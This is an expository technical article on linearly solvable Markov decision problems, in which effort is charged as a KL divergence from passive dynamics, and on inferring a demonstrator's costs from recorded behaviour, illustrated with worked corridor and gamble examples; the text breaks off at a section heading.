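# Passive dynamics and KL control costs as a model of human demonstrators

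## The linearly solvable model and how costs are inferred from it

A linearly solvable Markov decision problem (LMDP) models an agent that acts over time to keep its costs low. The agent moves among states, some of which have higher costs than others. At every step it chooses the probabilities of its next state, and it incurs a further cost for making them differ from what they would be without control. Researchers in control theory devised the model because it makes optimal behaviour easy to compute. They can also use it in reverse, starting with a record of how a person or an animal moved and calculating the costs under which that movement would have been optimal. This inference assumes that some default behaviour has no control cost and that effort is the statistical distance from it.

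### States, costs and the inverse problem

The LMDP is a relative of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of sequential decisions. A state is a description of the situation full enough that the future depends on the past only through it: the square a rat occupies in a maze, say, or the angle and speed of a pendulum. In an ordinary MDP the agent picks an action u, the action determines the probability of each next state, and the agent pays an immediate cost ℓ(x,u) that depends on the present state x and the action. A cheap step now may lead somewhere expensive, so the agent has to weigh the whole future. The cost-to-go v(x) does this bookkeeping. It is the expected total cost from x onward under optimal behaviour, and it satisfies the Bellman equation,

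```
v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x,u) + E[v(y)] }
```

where y is the next state and E averages over the states to which u may lead. The unknown v stands on both sides, and on the right it sits inside a minimisation. In general no formula solves this. Algorithms guess v, search over the actions, improve the guess and repeat.

The inverse problem is to infer the costs from behaviour. Engineers call it inverse optimal control. In machine learning, where researchers usually maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, it is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines it as inferring a reward function from a policy (a rule of behaviour) that was computed from it. The demonstrator is the person or animal whose recorded behaviour supplies the data.

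In ordinary MDPs, behaviour does not determine a unique cost function. A cost function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, point out that a continuum of less trivial cost functions usually fits a given behaviour too. This matters little to an engineer who only wants a machine to copy the expert. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) draws the same distinction for a different class of problems, where the true cost function cannot be identified if several fit, but the expert's policy can still be reconstructed. Psychologists and neuroscientists who want to know what the demonstrator cares about need the costs themselves, and Dvijotham and Todorov recommended the LMDP to these readers.

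### The model

An LMDP has no menu of actions. For each state x the passive dynamics p(y|x) give the probability of moving to state y when the agent exerts no control. The agent replaces them with the controlled dynamics π(y|x), which may be any probabilities at all under one restriction: wherever p(y|x) is zero, π(y|x) must be zero too. The support of a distribution is the set of transitions to which it gives non-zero probability, so the agent's choice is free within the support of the passive dynamics. Each step then costs

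```
ℓ(x,π) = q(x) + KL(π(·|x) || p(·|x))

KL(π(·|x) || p(·|x)) = sum over y of π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )
```

The first term, the state cost, is an arbitrary number for being in x and is the quantity to be inferred. The second, the control cost, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the controlled from the passive dynamics, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero when the two distributions agree and would be infinite if π used a transition that p excludes, which is why the support is restricted. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, notes that this restriction also prevents the agent from jumping straight to its goal or making any other physically impossible move.

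His smallest example is a coin toss. Heads has a state cost of 1, tails has a state cost of 0, and the coin is fair without control. Leaving it uncontrolled therefore costs 0.5 per toss on average. Forcing tails every time removes the state cost but adds a control cost of log 2, about 0.69, which is worse than no control. The optimum is to let heads come up with probability 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Optimal behaviour in an LMDP is in general random in this way, because making an outcome certain has a high control cost.

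### Optimal behaviour and the linear equation

The advantage of this cost is that the minimisation in the Bellman equation has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines. Define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), so that states with a low cost-to-go have a high desirability. Since v(y) = −log z(y), the Bellman equation becomes

```
v(x) = min over π of { q(x) + sum over y of π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (p(y|x) z(y)) ) }
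```

The sum looks like a KL divergence between π and the product p·z, except that p·z does not add up to one. Its total is

```
G[z](x) = sum over y of p(y|x) z(y)
```

which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the product by this total, and compensating outside the sum, gives

```
v(x) = min over π of { q(x) − log G[z](x) + KL(π(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G[z](x)) }
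```

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two arguments agree, so the optimal behaviour is

```
π(y|x) = p(y|x) z(y) / G[z](x)
```

What remains is v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x), and taking exponentials of the negatives gives the equation after which the model is named:

```
z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)
```

Each state's desirability, z, is a weighted sum of other states' desirabilities, with weights determined by p and q. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them by standard methods without searching over actions. At a terminal state, where the task ends, z is exp(−q).

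In the optimal policy, the passive dynamics p(y|x) describe the default behaviour and are independent of the costs. The desirability z(y) encodes the goals and does not depend on the current state x, so a next state gets the same weight from every state that can reach it. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, describes the result as a high-level controller, one that favours good states and leaves the route to the interaction with the uncontrolled dynamics. The odds between two possible next states are their passive odds multiplied by the ratio of their desirabilities. If all possible next states are equally desirable, the agent follows the passive dynamics and incurs no control cost.

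The derivation above is for tasks that end at a terminal state. If the agent instead minimises its average cost per step over an endless run, the policy keeps its form and the equation stays linear. If the agent discounts future costs, the equation is no longer linear, but the inverse method described below still applies.

### Origins

The exponential transformation is older than the model. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, traces it to Schrödinger and credits Fleming with first using it in control theory. Kappen studied systems that move continuously under noise and a control force, with a cost proportional to the square of the force. The transformation makes their optimality equation linear, provided that control has a higher cost in directions with less noise.

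Todorov's 2006 paper introduced the version with discrete states and a KL cost, and his 2009 paper connected it to the continuous-time version with a quadratic cost. When continuous time is divided into short steps, the passive and controlled dynamics over each step are bell curves with the same width but different centres, and the KL divergence between them is exactly the quadratic cost of the force over that step. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) recast Todorov's class of problems as the minimisation of a single KL divergence, called this KL control, and showed that Kappen's earlier method is a special case.

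These papers are mainly about computation and mention people or animals mostly as possible applications. Later work used the model to describe living agents. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* treats an animal's strategy as the controlled dynamics of an LMDP. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same control cost in a theory of planning and calls p the "default dynamics". The second paper also puts a weight λ on the control cost. Only the ratio of state costs to λ affects behaviour, so omitting the weight is equivalent to measuring state costs in units of λ.

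### A corridor, forwards

Take a corridor of four cells in a row, with the exit in cell 4. Without control the walker drifts: from cells 2 and 3 it moves one cell left or right with probability one half each, and from cell 1 it either stays or moves to cell 2, again with probability one half. Each step spent in cells 1 to 3 costs log 2, or 0.693, and the exit costs nothing. Then exp(−q) is one half in the first three cells, z(4) = 1, and the linear equation reads

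```
z(1) = (z(1) + z(2)) / 4
z(2) = (z(1) + z(3)) / 4
z(3) = (z(2) + 1) / 4
```

The solution is z = 1/41, 3/41, 11/41 and 1. Everything else follows from the formulas above.

| Cell | State cost | Desirability | Cost-to-go | Probability of stepping back (in cell 1: staying) | Probability of stepping forward | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.024 | 3.71 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.131 |
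| 2 | 0.693 | 0.073 | 2.61 | 1/12 | 11/12 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.268 | 1.32 | 3/44 | 41/44 | 0.444 |
| 4 (exit) | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

One cell from the exit, the optimal walker still turns back 3 times in 44. These turns are optimal because suppressing them would add 0.249 to the control cost and reduce the expected future cost by only 0.178. An observer who assumed an ordinary MDP would count them as mistakes. The walker's preference between moves is weakest in cell 1, where the alternatives are only one cell apart and so differ least in desirability.

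### The same corridor, backwards

Now suppose an observer who knows the passive dynamics but not the costs has watched a demonstrator in this corridor. The observer recorded 40 transitions from cell 1, of which 10 were stays and 30 were steps forward. There were 2 steps back and 22 forward from cell 2, and 3 back and 41 forward from cell 3.

Because the passive odds are even in every cell, the recorded odds are themselves ratios of desirabilities. The 30 to 10 in cell 1 makes z(2) three times z(1). The 22 to 2 in cell 2 makes z(3) eleven times z(1), and the 41 to 3 in cell 3 makes z(4) forty-one thirds of z(2), hence 41 times z(1). So the desirabilities stand in the ratio 1 : 3 : 11 : 41, as they should. To get the costs, solve the linear equation for q:

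```
q(x) = log G[z](x) − log z(x)
```

In cell 1 the average next desirability is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the cell's own desirability is 1, so q is the log of their ratio, log 2. The corresponding values are (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and 3 in cell 2, and (3 + 41)/2 = 22 and 11 in cell 3, so q is log 2 in those cells too. These inferred costs match the original ones.

The data do not determine the overall scale of z, since multiplying every desirability by the same number changes no probability. In the corridor, the scale affects only the cost of the exit, and setting that cost to zero by convention fixes the scale. In a task that never ends and is scored by average cost, the data determine q only up to an added constant.

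The counts here were chosen to match the optimal policy exactly. Real counts never do, and one then looks for the desirabilities that make the whole record most probable. Dvijotham and Todorov carry out this maximum-likelihood fit in terms of v, by minimising

```
L(v) = sum over y of a(y) v(y)  +  sum over x of b(x) log( sum over y of p(y|x) exp(−v(y)) )
```

where a(y) counts the arrivals in each state and b(x) the departures from it. Given p, the fit needs no record of which departure went with which arrival. The function is convex in v, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck; written in terms of z it loses that property. The fit also never solves the forward problem. Earlier methods had to do so again and again, once for each guess at the costs, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method of 2008 that Dvijotham and Todorov identify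 as the special case with uniform passive dynamics.

Their tests support the computational claims. On a discretised pendulum task, the policy recovered from the optimal transition probabilities had an average cost of 13.06, indistinguishable from the optimum. Two earlier methods had average costs of 41.15 and 57.21, partly because they had to use coarse grids of actions. A harder trial used data from an ordinary MDP, a grid world with obstacles, so the model's assumptions about the source were strictly false. The recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40, and the inferred cost-to-go closely resembled the true one. In both trials, though, the algorithm received exact frequencies, equivalent to infinite data, and the demonstrator was a computed optimum rather than a person or animal.

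Inference works less well with finite data. With 12,000 transitions from a pendulum that had to swing like a metronome, a separate estimate for each state did quite poorly, and a good result required a smooth function built from a few adjustable bump-shaped functions. States where no recorded transition lands are an even harder problem. When Todorov inferred the cost-to-go for a simulated car on a hill in 2009, using 20 transitions per state, he had to leave those states blank on the map.

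### The uniqueness claim

Dvijotham and Todorov's central theoretical claim is that in an LMDP "the cost and value functions are uniquely defined given the policy" (their value function is the cost-to-go). The corridor shows why, because dividing π by p gives the desirabilities up to scale, and the desirabilities give q. This was a strong claim, given that eleven years later *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still remarked that little was known about which MDPs have identifiable rewards, or whether any do.

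The inferred costs are unique because an LMDP has only one unknown cost per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses a related family of problems, in which the agent earns a bonus for randomness and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but a policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers. As a result, the value function can be anything, and for each choice of it there is a reward function that produces the observed policy. In an LMDP, a preference for one move over another can come only from the states the moves lead to or from the KL term, which p already fixes. If the demonstrator in the corridor simply disliked turning left, the model could account for the dislike only through the costs of the cells.

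The published claim also omits a condition, which is that a policy determines the costs uniquely only if its comparisons link all the states. A policy directly compares the desirabilities only of states that can follow the same state. In the corridor, cell 1 can lead to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 to cells 2 and 4, and these comparisons link all four cells. If cell 1 always led to cell 2, odd cells would be compared only with odd cells and even cells only with even cells. Doubling the desirability of cells 1 and 3 would then leave every probability in the policy unchanged, but the inferred cost would fall by log 2 in those two cells and rise by log 2 in cell 2. A passive chance of staying put in any one of the first three cells is enough to prevent this, so the condition is easy to meet in practice.

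The larger qualification, which Dvijotham and Todorov state when they set up the inverse problem, is that the passive dynamics must be supplied as an input. This is a modest requirement for a pendulum or a robot arm, because gravity, springs and friction determine what happens when the motors are off. A person has no equivalent motors-off state, and the observed transitions alone cannot determine both the costs and the transition probabilities (*Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*). Anyone who applies the model to a human demonstrator must therefore get p from another source, and the inferred costs depend on that choice as much as on the recorded behaviour.

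## What the KL control cost charges for

The passive dynamics affect the inferred costs only through the control cost, so the definition of effort in that cost matters a great deal. In an LMDP, effort means changing the transition probabilities from those of the passive dynamics, rather than force or work, as it might in mechanics.

### A price for each outcome

Todorov gave the control cost an economic reading when he introduced the model in 2006. Before each step the agent sets a price for every possible next state y,

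```
u(y|x) = log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )
```

and after the step it pays the price of the state that occurred. The price is positive if the agent has made that state more likely than it would be without control. If the agent has made it less likely, the price is negative and the agent collects a payment. The KL divergence is the payment that the agent expects before it knows the outcome.

In cell 3 of the corridor, for example, the passive dynamics p move the walker either way with probability one half, while the optimal policy π moves it forward 41 times in 44. The log ratio log(π/p) is log(82/44), or 0.62, for the forward step and −1.99 for the backward step. Weighted by how often the steps occur under π, these average to the control cost of 0.444. The forward step leads to the exit, where the cost-to-go is zero, and the backward step leads to cell 2, where it is 2.61, so the log ratio plus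 the cost-to-go is 0.62 in both cases. Under the optimal policy, if one next state has a lower cost-to-go than another, its log ratio is always higher by the same amount. An observer who divides π by p is using these log ratios to measure how much control cost the demonstrator would accept.

Forcing tails on a fair coin has a KL cost of 0.69 nats, but forcing an outcome with a passive probability of 0.01 has a KL cost of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Raising the same outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 has a KL cost of only 1.6 nats, which is the average of two equally likely log ratios of controlled to passive probability: 3.9 when the outcome occurs and −0.68 when it doesn't. Most of the 4.6 nats therefore comes from raising the probability from 0.5 to 1. The agent cannot produce an outcome with zero passive probability, because the KL cost would be infinite.

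The control cost of a step within the support of the passive dynamics is at most −log of the smallest non-zero passive probability. Todorov used this bound to compute shortest paths through a network. The passive dynamics were a random walk on the network, and every node except the destination had the same state cost. When he made that state cost very large, the control costs became negligible, and the cost-to-go divided by the state cost approached the number of steps to the destination. Strong enough preferences can therefore override any passive dynamics, as long as the necessary moves are within the support.

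The KL control cost depends only on probabilities, not on distance, force, or whether the agent moves or rests. In cell 1 of the corridor, forcing the walker to stay costs 0.69 nats, the same as forcing a step forward. The agent incurs a cost when it is selective about where it goes next. Todorov illustrated this in 2009 with a small network in which two routes of equal length lead from one node to the goal. At that node the optimal agent incurs no control cost, but at another it has to pick out one particular neighbour, which costs 0.6. Other things being equal, the cost-to-go is lower where a task can be finished in several ways, and Todorov counts this tolerance for error among the model's attractions.

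KL costs add up along a path. Forcing ten fair coins to land tails costs 6.9 nats, the log of 1,024, which is also minus the log of the probability that all ten land tails by chance. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) derives a related result, that the path an optimal agent is most likely to take is the one with the smallest sum of state costs and −log p over its transitions. A transition therefore adds more to the sum the less probable it is under the passive dynamics.

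### From outcomes to forces

A moving arm has no short list of next states to price. In the continuous version of the model the state changes according to

```
dx = a(x) dt + B(x) (u dt + σ dω)
```

where a(x) is the drift without control, u is now the control force, dω is random disturbance and σ is its size. The factor B(x) determines how force and disturbance act on the state. Take one dimension with B = 1 and a short time step h. Without control the next position y follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean m = x + h·a(x) and variance s² = hσ². Control moves the mean by d = hu and leaves the variance alone. The price of landing at y is then

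```
log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) ) = [ (y − m)² − (y − m − d)² ] / (2s²)
                       = [ 2d(y − m) − d² ] / (2s²)
```

Under the controlled dynamics y − m has the average value d, so the expected price is

```
KL = (2d² − d²) / (2s²) = d² / (2s²) = h u² / (2σ²)
```

The control cost per unit of time is the squared control divided by 2σ². *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* gives the same equality for whole paths in many dimensions, where the KL divergence is half the expected total of the squared input, weighted by the inverse of the noise covariance.

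Effort is therefore displacement measured relative to the noise. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation has a control cost of 0.5 nats, and shifting it by two has a control cost of 2 nats. If the noise in a hand movement has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a 2 cm shift has a control cost of 2 nats. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, the control cost of the same shift falls to 0.125 nats. The control cost is lower where noise is larger because the noise might well have produced the same displacement without control. Dvijotham and Todorov call this feature unusual.

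They also require noise and control to be interchangeable. Whatever control can do must be possible by chance, and the reverse. Suppose control acts in a direction where there is no noise. The passive distribution has no width in that direction, so any push takes the state outside the support and the price is infinite. Noise in a direction that control cannot reach causes a different problem, since the optimality equation keeps a non-linear term and the exponential transformation no longer removes it. In the supplement to his 2009 paper Todorov gives the exact condition under which the non-linear terms cancel,

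```
C Cᵀ = B R⁻¹ Bᵀ
```

where C describes how the noise enters and R contains the weights of a quadratic control cost. If each control acts on a direction of its own with equal strength, a direction with four times the noise variance must have a quarter of the effort cost. A point mass moved by a force satisfies the part about directions, because force and random jolts both change its velocity and neither moves its position directly. A boat with an engine that pushes only forwards, in a gusty crosswind, does not.

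By the same formula, the cost of any fixed push grows without limit as the noise σ shrinks, and it is infinite at σ = 0. With the state costs held fixed, moving an arm that had no noise would never be worthwhile. The optimal control is proportional to σ², so if one of two equally strong actuators were twice as noisy as the other, the agent would drive it four times as hard.

### Noise and effort in human movement

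In the LMDP, noise is present before any command and lowers the command's control cost. Human muscles are also noisy, but their noise grows with the command. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, review the evidence that the variability of human movements increases linearly with the size of the control signal. They credit Harris and Wolpert (1998) with showing how much this matters for planning movements. A large command makes the outcome less predictable, so a person who needs to be accurate has a reason to keep commands small.

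The KL cost handles such noise badly. Suppose a command multiplies the variance of a step by a factor r. The KL divergence then contains, besides the term for the shift, an additional term

```
(r − 1 − log r) / 2
```

which does not shrink when the steps become shorter. If the variance doubles, the term is 0.15 nats per step. That is 15 nats for a movement divided into 100 steps and 153 nats for the same movement divided into 1,000, and in continuous time it is infinite. The agent pays for its own tremor as though it had chosen it. An observer would make the matching mistake in reverse. Dividing a wide π by a narrow p gives a desirability that climbs towards both extremes, as if the demonstrator had been aiming for the outliers.

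Metabolic effort is a further difficulty, because the energy a movement uses need not rise with its improbability. *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge*, which applies a KL cost to brain activity, notes that the cost has a clear meaning in information theory but no explicit physical interpretation so far, and gives mechanical work as the natural physical alternative. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* lists energy and a KL measure of complexity as separate limits on an animal, which fits KL as a cost of thinking better than as a cost of muscular effort. For example, if a person on a staircase landing would go up or down with equal probability, forcing either move has a KL cost of 0.69 nats, although climbing is harder work. The state costs cannot account for this difference unless the state also records the direction of travel.

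Researchers who infer costs from human movement can avoid the problem by giving noise and effort separate parameters. The model of Schultheis and colleagues has linear dynamics with two kinds of motor noise, one constant and one proportional to the command. The agent observes its own state through noisy senses. Its costs are quadratic, and the weight on commands can be set independently of the noise. An experimenter sees the movement but not the commands or the agent's estimate of its own position, so the method keeps a running probability distribution over that estimate and searches for the costs that make the recorded movements most likely. Unlike inference in an LMDP, the method has to solve the forward problem for each guess at the costs.

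Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-joint arm reaching for a target. It had to recover three costs, one for commands throughout the movement and two for any velocity and acceleration left at the end. With 100 simulated movements per trial, the error of the estimates on a logarithmic scale was 0.027. When the researchers removed the command-dependent noise from the inference, the error rose to 1.766. When they replaced it with constant noise of the correct average size, the error was still 0.702, and an experimenter with real data would not normally know that average. The comparison favours their method, because the same model generated the data, and none of the competitors was an LMDP. But it does show that if people's noise grows with their commands, an observer who treats it as constant can get their costs badly wrong. The only real movements in the study came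 from a rhesus monkey. Simulations with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the recorded reaches, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

In that study the noise was an input, but Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control with local linearization for non-linear partially observable systems*, inferred it together with the costs. Their reaching task used a simulated arm with two joints, and they inferred four parameters: the cost of actions, the cost of velocity at the end of the movement, the motor noise and the sensory noise. They drew 100 sets of values, simulated 50 movements for each, and recovered the values with a median relative error of 0.11. In a navigation task the error was 0.31.

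For comparison, Straub and colleagues adapted maximum causal entropy inference, a relative of the KL model in which an agent's variability comes from a reward for random choice. Its errors were 0.93 for reaching and 1.99 for navigation, and it did especially badly on the noise parameters. It also had no model of the agent's imperfect senses, so its failure does not isolate the effect of treating variability as chosen. A more informative result is that, under the new method, the likelihood over pairs of action cost and motor noise had a clear peak close to the true pair, even though raising either value changes how the arm reaches. On simulated data, behaviour therefore contains enough information to tell effort from noise, at least when the observer knows the mathematical form of both. The KL cost fixes the relation between the two in advance of any data. Straub and colleagues did not apply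 their method to recorded human movements.

### What rescaling can absorb

A defender of the KL cost can answer that its unit is arbitrary. Let a person's true effort cost be (r/2)u² per unit of time, where r is now a constant independent of the noise. Dividing all of the person's costs by rσ² leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged and turns the effort cost into u²/(2σ²), which is the KL cost. The LMDP is then an exact model of this person, with state costs q/(rσ²) in place of q. The divisor rσ² is the weight λ that *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* places on its control cost. If λ shrinks in proportion to σ², the weighted control cost stays finite as the noise goes to zero.

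This answer is correct for one movable part with constant noise, but it puts the inferred state costs in units that depend on the person. If two people have the same true state costs and the same r, but one has a quarter of the other's noise variance, the steadier person's inferred state costs will be four times as large, even if the observer knows both noise levels exactly. That person will seem to care four times as much about everything. The inferred state costs can therefore be used to compare states for one person, but not to compare people.

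A single constant also cannot correct a mismatch between directions. If a person's left arm is noisier than the right but no easier to move, the ratio of effort costs that KL control requires is wrong, and dividing both costs by the same number does not change the ratio. A constant fails too when the noise changes with the command, because there is no single σ² to divide by.

A bolder defence is to build the true costs of actions into the passive dynamics. Todorov's method for converting ordinary MDPs into LMDPs does this by solving, in each state, for passive dynamics p and a state cost q such that q plus the KL cost of each action equals that action's prescribed cost. This works if all actions in a state have the same possible next states and no action's transition probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. In 2009 Todorov tested the method on a problem in which a machine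 deteriorates unless its owner pays for repairs. The converted problem gave a policy 0.9% worse than the true optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse.

Suppose a person can push left at a cost of 1 or push right at a cost of 2, and each push succeeds with probability 0.9. The method reproduces these costs with a state cost of 0.95 and passive probabilities of 0.78 for left and 0.22 for right. But the person need not have any tendency to drift left. The passive probability of left is above one half only because pushing right costs more. An observer who estimated p from how the person moves when idle would have no reason to get 0.78. The defence keeps the KL formula but gives up the claim that p describes behaviour without control, which is the claim that makes it possible to measure p.

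### Rényi control costs

The KL divergence is one member of a family of divergences named after Alfréd Rényi, and other members also lead to linear equations. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replace the control cost with

```
1/(α(α − 1)) · log( sum over y of p(y|x)^α π(y|x)^(1−α) )
```

where α is an adjustable number. As α approaches zero the expression becomes the KL divergence of π from p. Other values change the price of improbable outcomes, as these costs in nats show.

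| Change in the probability of an outcome | α = −1 | α = 0 (KL) | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to certainty | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| From 0.01 to 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| From 0.01 to certainty | 2.30 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

For α below 1, forcing an outcome of passive probability p costs log(1/p)/(1 − α). This cost rises with α, and at α = 1 and above the agent cannot make an outcome certain, because it has to leave some probability on everything that could happen passively. Partial changes can cost less than under KL. For example, raising an outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 costs less at α = 1/2. For α between 0 and 1, putting some probability on outcomes outside the passive support has a finite cost, but it is never optimal because the best policy is still proportional to p(y|x) exp(−v(y)).

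The parameter α also changes how the agent treats risk. An agent with positive α minimises, roughly, its average total cost plus a penalty for the variance of that cost, while one with negative α accepts more variance for a chance at a lower cost. Dvijotham and Todorov simulated a point mass on a landscape with two hills, where higher was better and the taller hill was steeper. With α = 0.1, the mass kept mostly to the lower, broader hill, where a small disturbance was less likely to dislodge it. With α = −0.1 it preferred the taller hill, and with α = 0 it divided its time almost evenly between the two.

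For continuous movement, switching from KL to Rényi divergence still leaves effort tied to motor noise. Between two normal distributions with equal variance s² and means d apart, the Rényi cost is d²/(2s²) for every α, the same as the KL cost. The choices in the hill simulation differed because of the attitude to risk, not because pushing was penalized differently.

In discrete problems, α directly affects inference. The ratio of π to p still gives the cost-to-go up to a constant for any α, but computing the state costs from it requires α. In the previous section, the corridor record gave equal state costs of 0.69 in cells 1 to 3. If the observer assumes α = 1/2, the same record and passive dynamics give 0.62, 0.44 and 0.41, as though the walker minded the corridor less near the exit. With α = −1 they give 0.80, 0.96 and 0.97, as though the walker minded it more there. In *Linearly Solvable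 Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov extend their inverse method to the corresponding family of games, but the observer must already know α.

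## The assumption that the demonstrator chooses the next-state distribution

In an LMDP the demonstrator can choose any distribution over next states within the support of the passive dynamics. In most real decisions a person chooses an action, and the outcome depends partly on chance. A driver on an icy road can choose to brake but cannot choose the probability that the tyres grip. An observer who models the driver as choosing both will mistake some of the driver's luck for preference.

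### Deterministic worlds and short time steps

When every action has exactly one result, choosing an action also chooses the next state. If the walker in the corridor steps forward with probability 3/4, then cell 2 is the next cell with probability 3/4. As long as only one action leads to each next state, a distribution over actions is also a distribution over next states, and the KL cost is the same for both. Text generation works like this, since the word a language model generates is the word added to the text. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the LMDP method with uniform passive dynamics. Similarly, Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in a deterministic world this method is identical to its successor, maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator chooses only actions.

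The assumption fails less obviously for continuous movement. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, point out that it fails even for a linear system with Gaussian noise if time advances in discrete steps. A controller that acts before the noise arrives can shift the mean of the next state but cannot reduce its variance. Suppose the next position y of a hand, measured from a target, has a passive variance of 1, and the cost-to-go is y²/2. The LMDP agent multiplies the passive distribution by exp(−y²/2), which halves the variance, while an ordinary controller would leave it at 1.

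The discrepancy shrinks if the same movement is divided into many short steps. With 100 steps, each with a passive variance of 0.01, the LMDP agent narrows the spread of any single step by at most 1%. The final variance is still one half, but the agent now achieves it almost entirely by correcting earlier disturbances, which an ordinary controller can also do. Ito and Kashima accept the LMDP as an approximation here, with an error that falls as the steps get shorter. The model therefore suits a demonstrator who can keep correcting a movement much better than one who throws a dart or places a bet and then has to wait for the result.

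Ito and Kashima also prove that when the steps are not short and noise adds to the command, letting the controller choose the next-state distribution freely is equivalent to letting it see the noise before choosing the command. To have this freedom, a person would have to know about each tremor in advance and cancel the unwanted part of it.

### A gamble with two buttons

Suppose a demonstrator can press one of two buttons. Button A has a cost of 0 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 5 otherwise, so its expected cost is 4.5. Button B always has a cost of 2. Under the passive dynamics, each button has probability 0.5. An LMDP agent chooses among the three outcomes with probabilities proportional to p·exp(−cost), where p is the outcome's probability under the passive dynamics. An ordinary agent chooses between the two buttons with probabilities proportional to exp(−expected cost), and then gets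 whichever outcome the button produces.

| Outcome | Cost | Passive probability | LMDP agent | Agent that chooses buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, win | 0 | 0.05 | 0.414 | 0.008 |
| A, lose | 5 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.561 | 0.924 |

The LMDP agent ends on A's branch 44% of the time, while the agent that chooses buttons presses A about 8% of the time. The LMDP agent wins on 94% of its visits to A's branch, although pressing A wins only one time in ten. It can do this because any outcome with a non-zero passive probability has a finite control cost.

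Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the difference to how each agent values an action with uncertain results. If P(y|a) is the probability that action a leads to y, the values in terms of costs are

```
free choice of outcomes:   Q(a) = −log( sum over y of P(y|a) exp(−v(y)) )
choice of actions only:    Q(a) = sum over y of P(y|a) v(y)
```

Both formulas give 2 for button B. For button A, the lower formula gives 4.5 but the upper one gives 2.24, because a single good outcome dominates its sum of exponentials. Raising the cost of losing from 5 to five million would raise the upper formula's result only to 2.30, and the LMDP agent would still end on A's branch 42% of the time. Levine explains that an agent with even a little influence over chance would use it to remove the unlikely but terrible results of risky actions, so risky actions look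 safe to it.

### What an observer would conclude about risk

Suppose the demonstrator is an ordinary person who presses A 8% of the time, and the observer inverts an LMDP with the correct passive dynamics. The observer divides the frequency of each outcome by its passive probability. The ratio is 0.008/0.05 for the win on A and 0.068/0.45 for the loss. Computed from unrounded frequencies, both ratios are 0.152, because A leads to a win in the same proportion of presses whoever presses it. The observer therefore infers equal costs for winning and losing. If B's cost is set at 2, both costs are 4.5, which is the expected cost of pressing A, and the person appears not to care whether they win.

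An observer might instead know the costs of winning and losing, perhaps because the gamble is for money, and infer the cost of B only from how often the person presses each button. Under the LMDP, a person who presses A so rarely must find B extremely attractive. The inferred cost of B is −0.26, which would mean that the person prefers B, a certain cost of 2, to a certain win. The person has only compared average costs, but would appear severely averse to risk.

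Gleave and Toyer describe a standard test of the same error, simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal by a safe route of two steps or try a shortcut of one step. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a trap that is 100 times as bad as the goal is good. A maximum entropy model treats the agent as able to choose success on the shortcut, with a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the better expected result. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes the task in a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from people, because many such algorithms derive from the maximum entropy method.

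Some people overrate their chances, and the LMDP might describe their choices better than an ordinary model. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates an optimistic person who heads for a large reward beside a hole when the rational policy is to move away from the hole. In the gamble, an optimistic agent that chooses buttons and believes that A wins 55% of the time would press A 44% of the time, as often as the LMDP agent. But the optimist would win on only a tenth of those presses, while the LMDP agent would win on 94%. Recording outcomes as well as button presses would therefore distinguish the two.

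### Causal entropy

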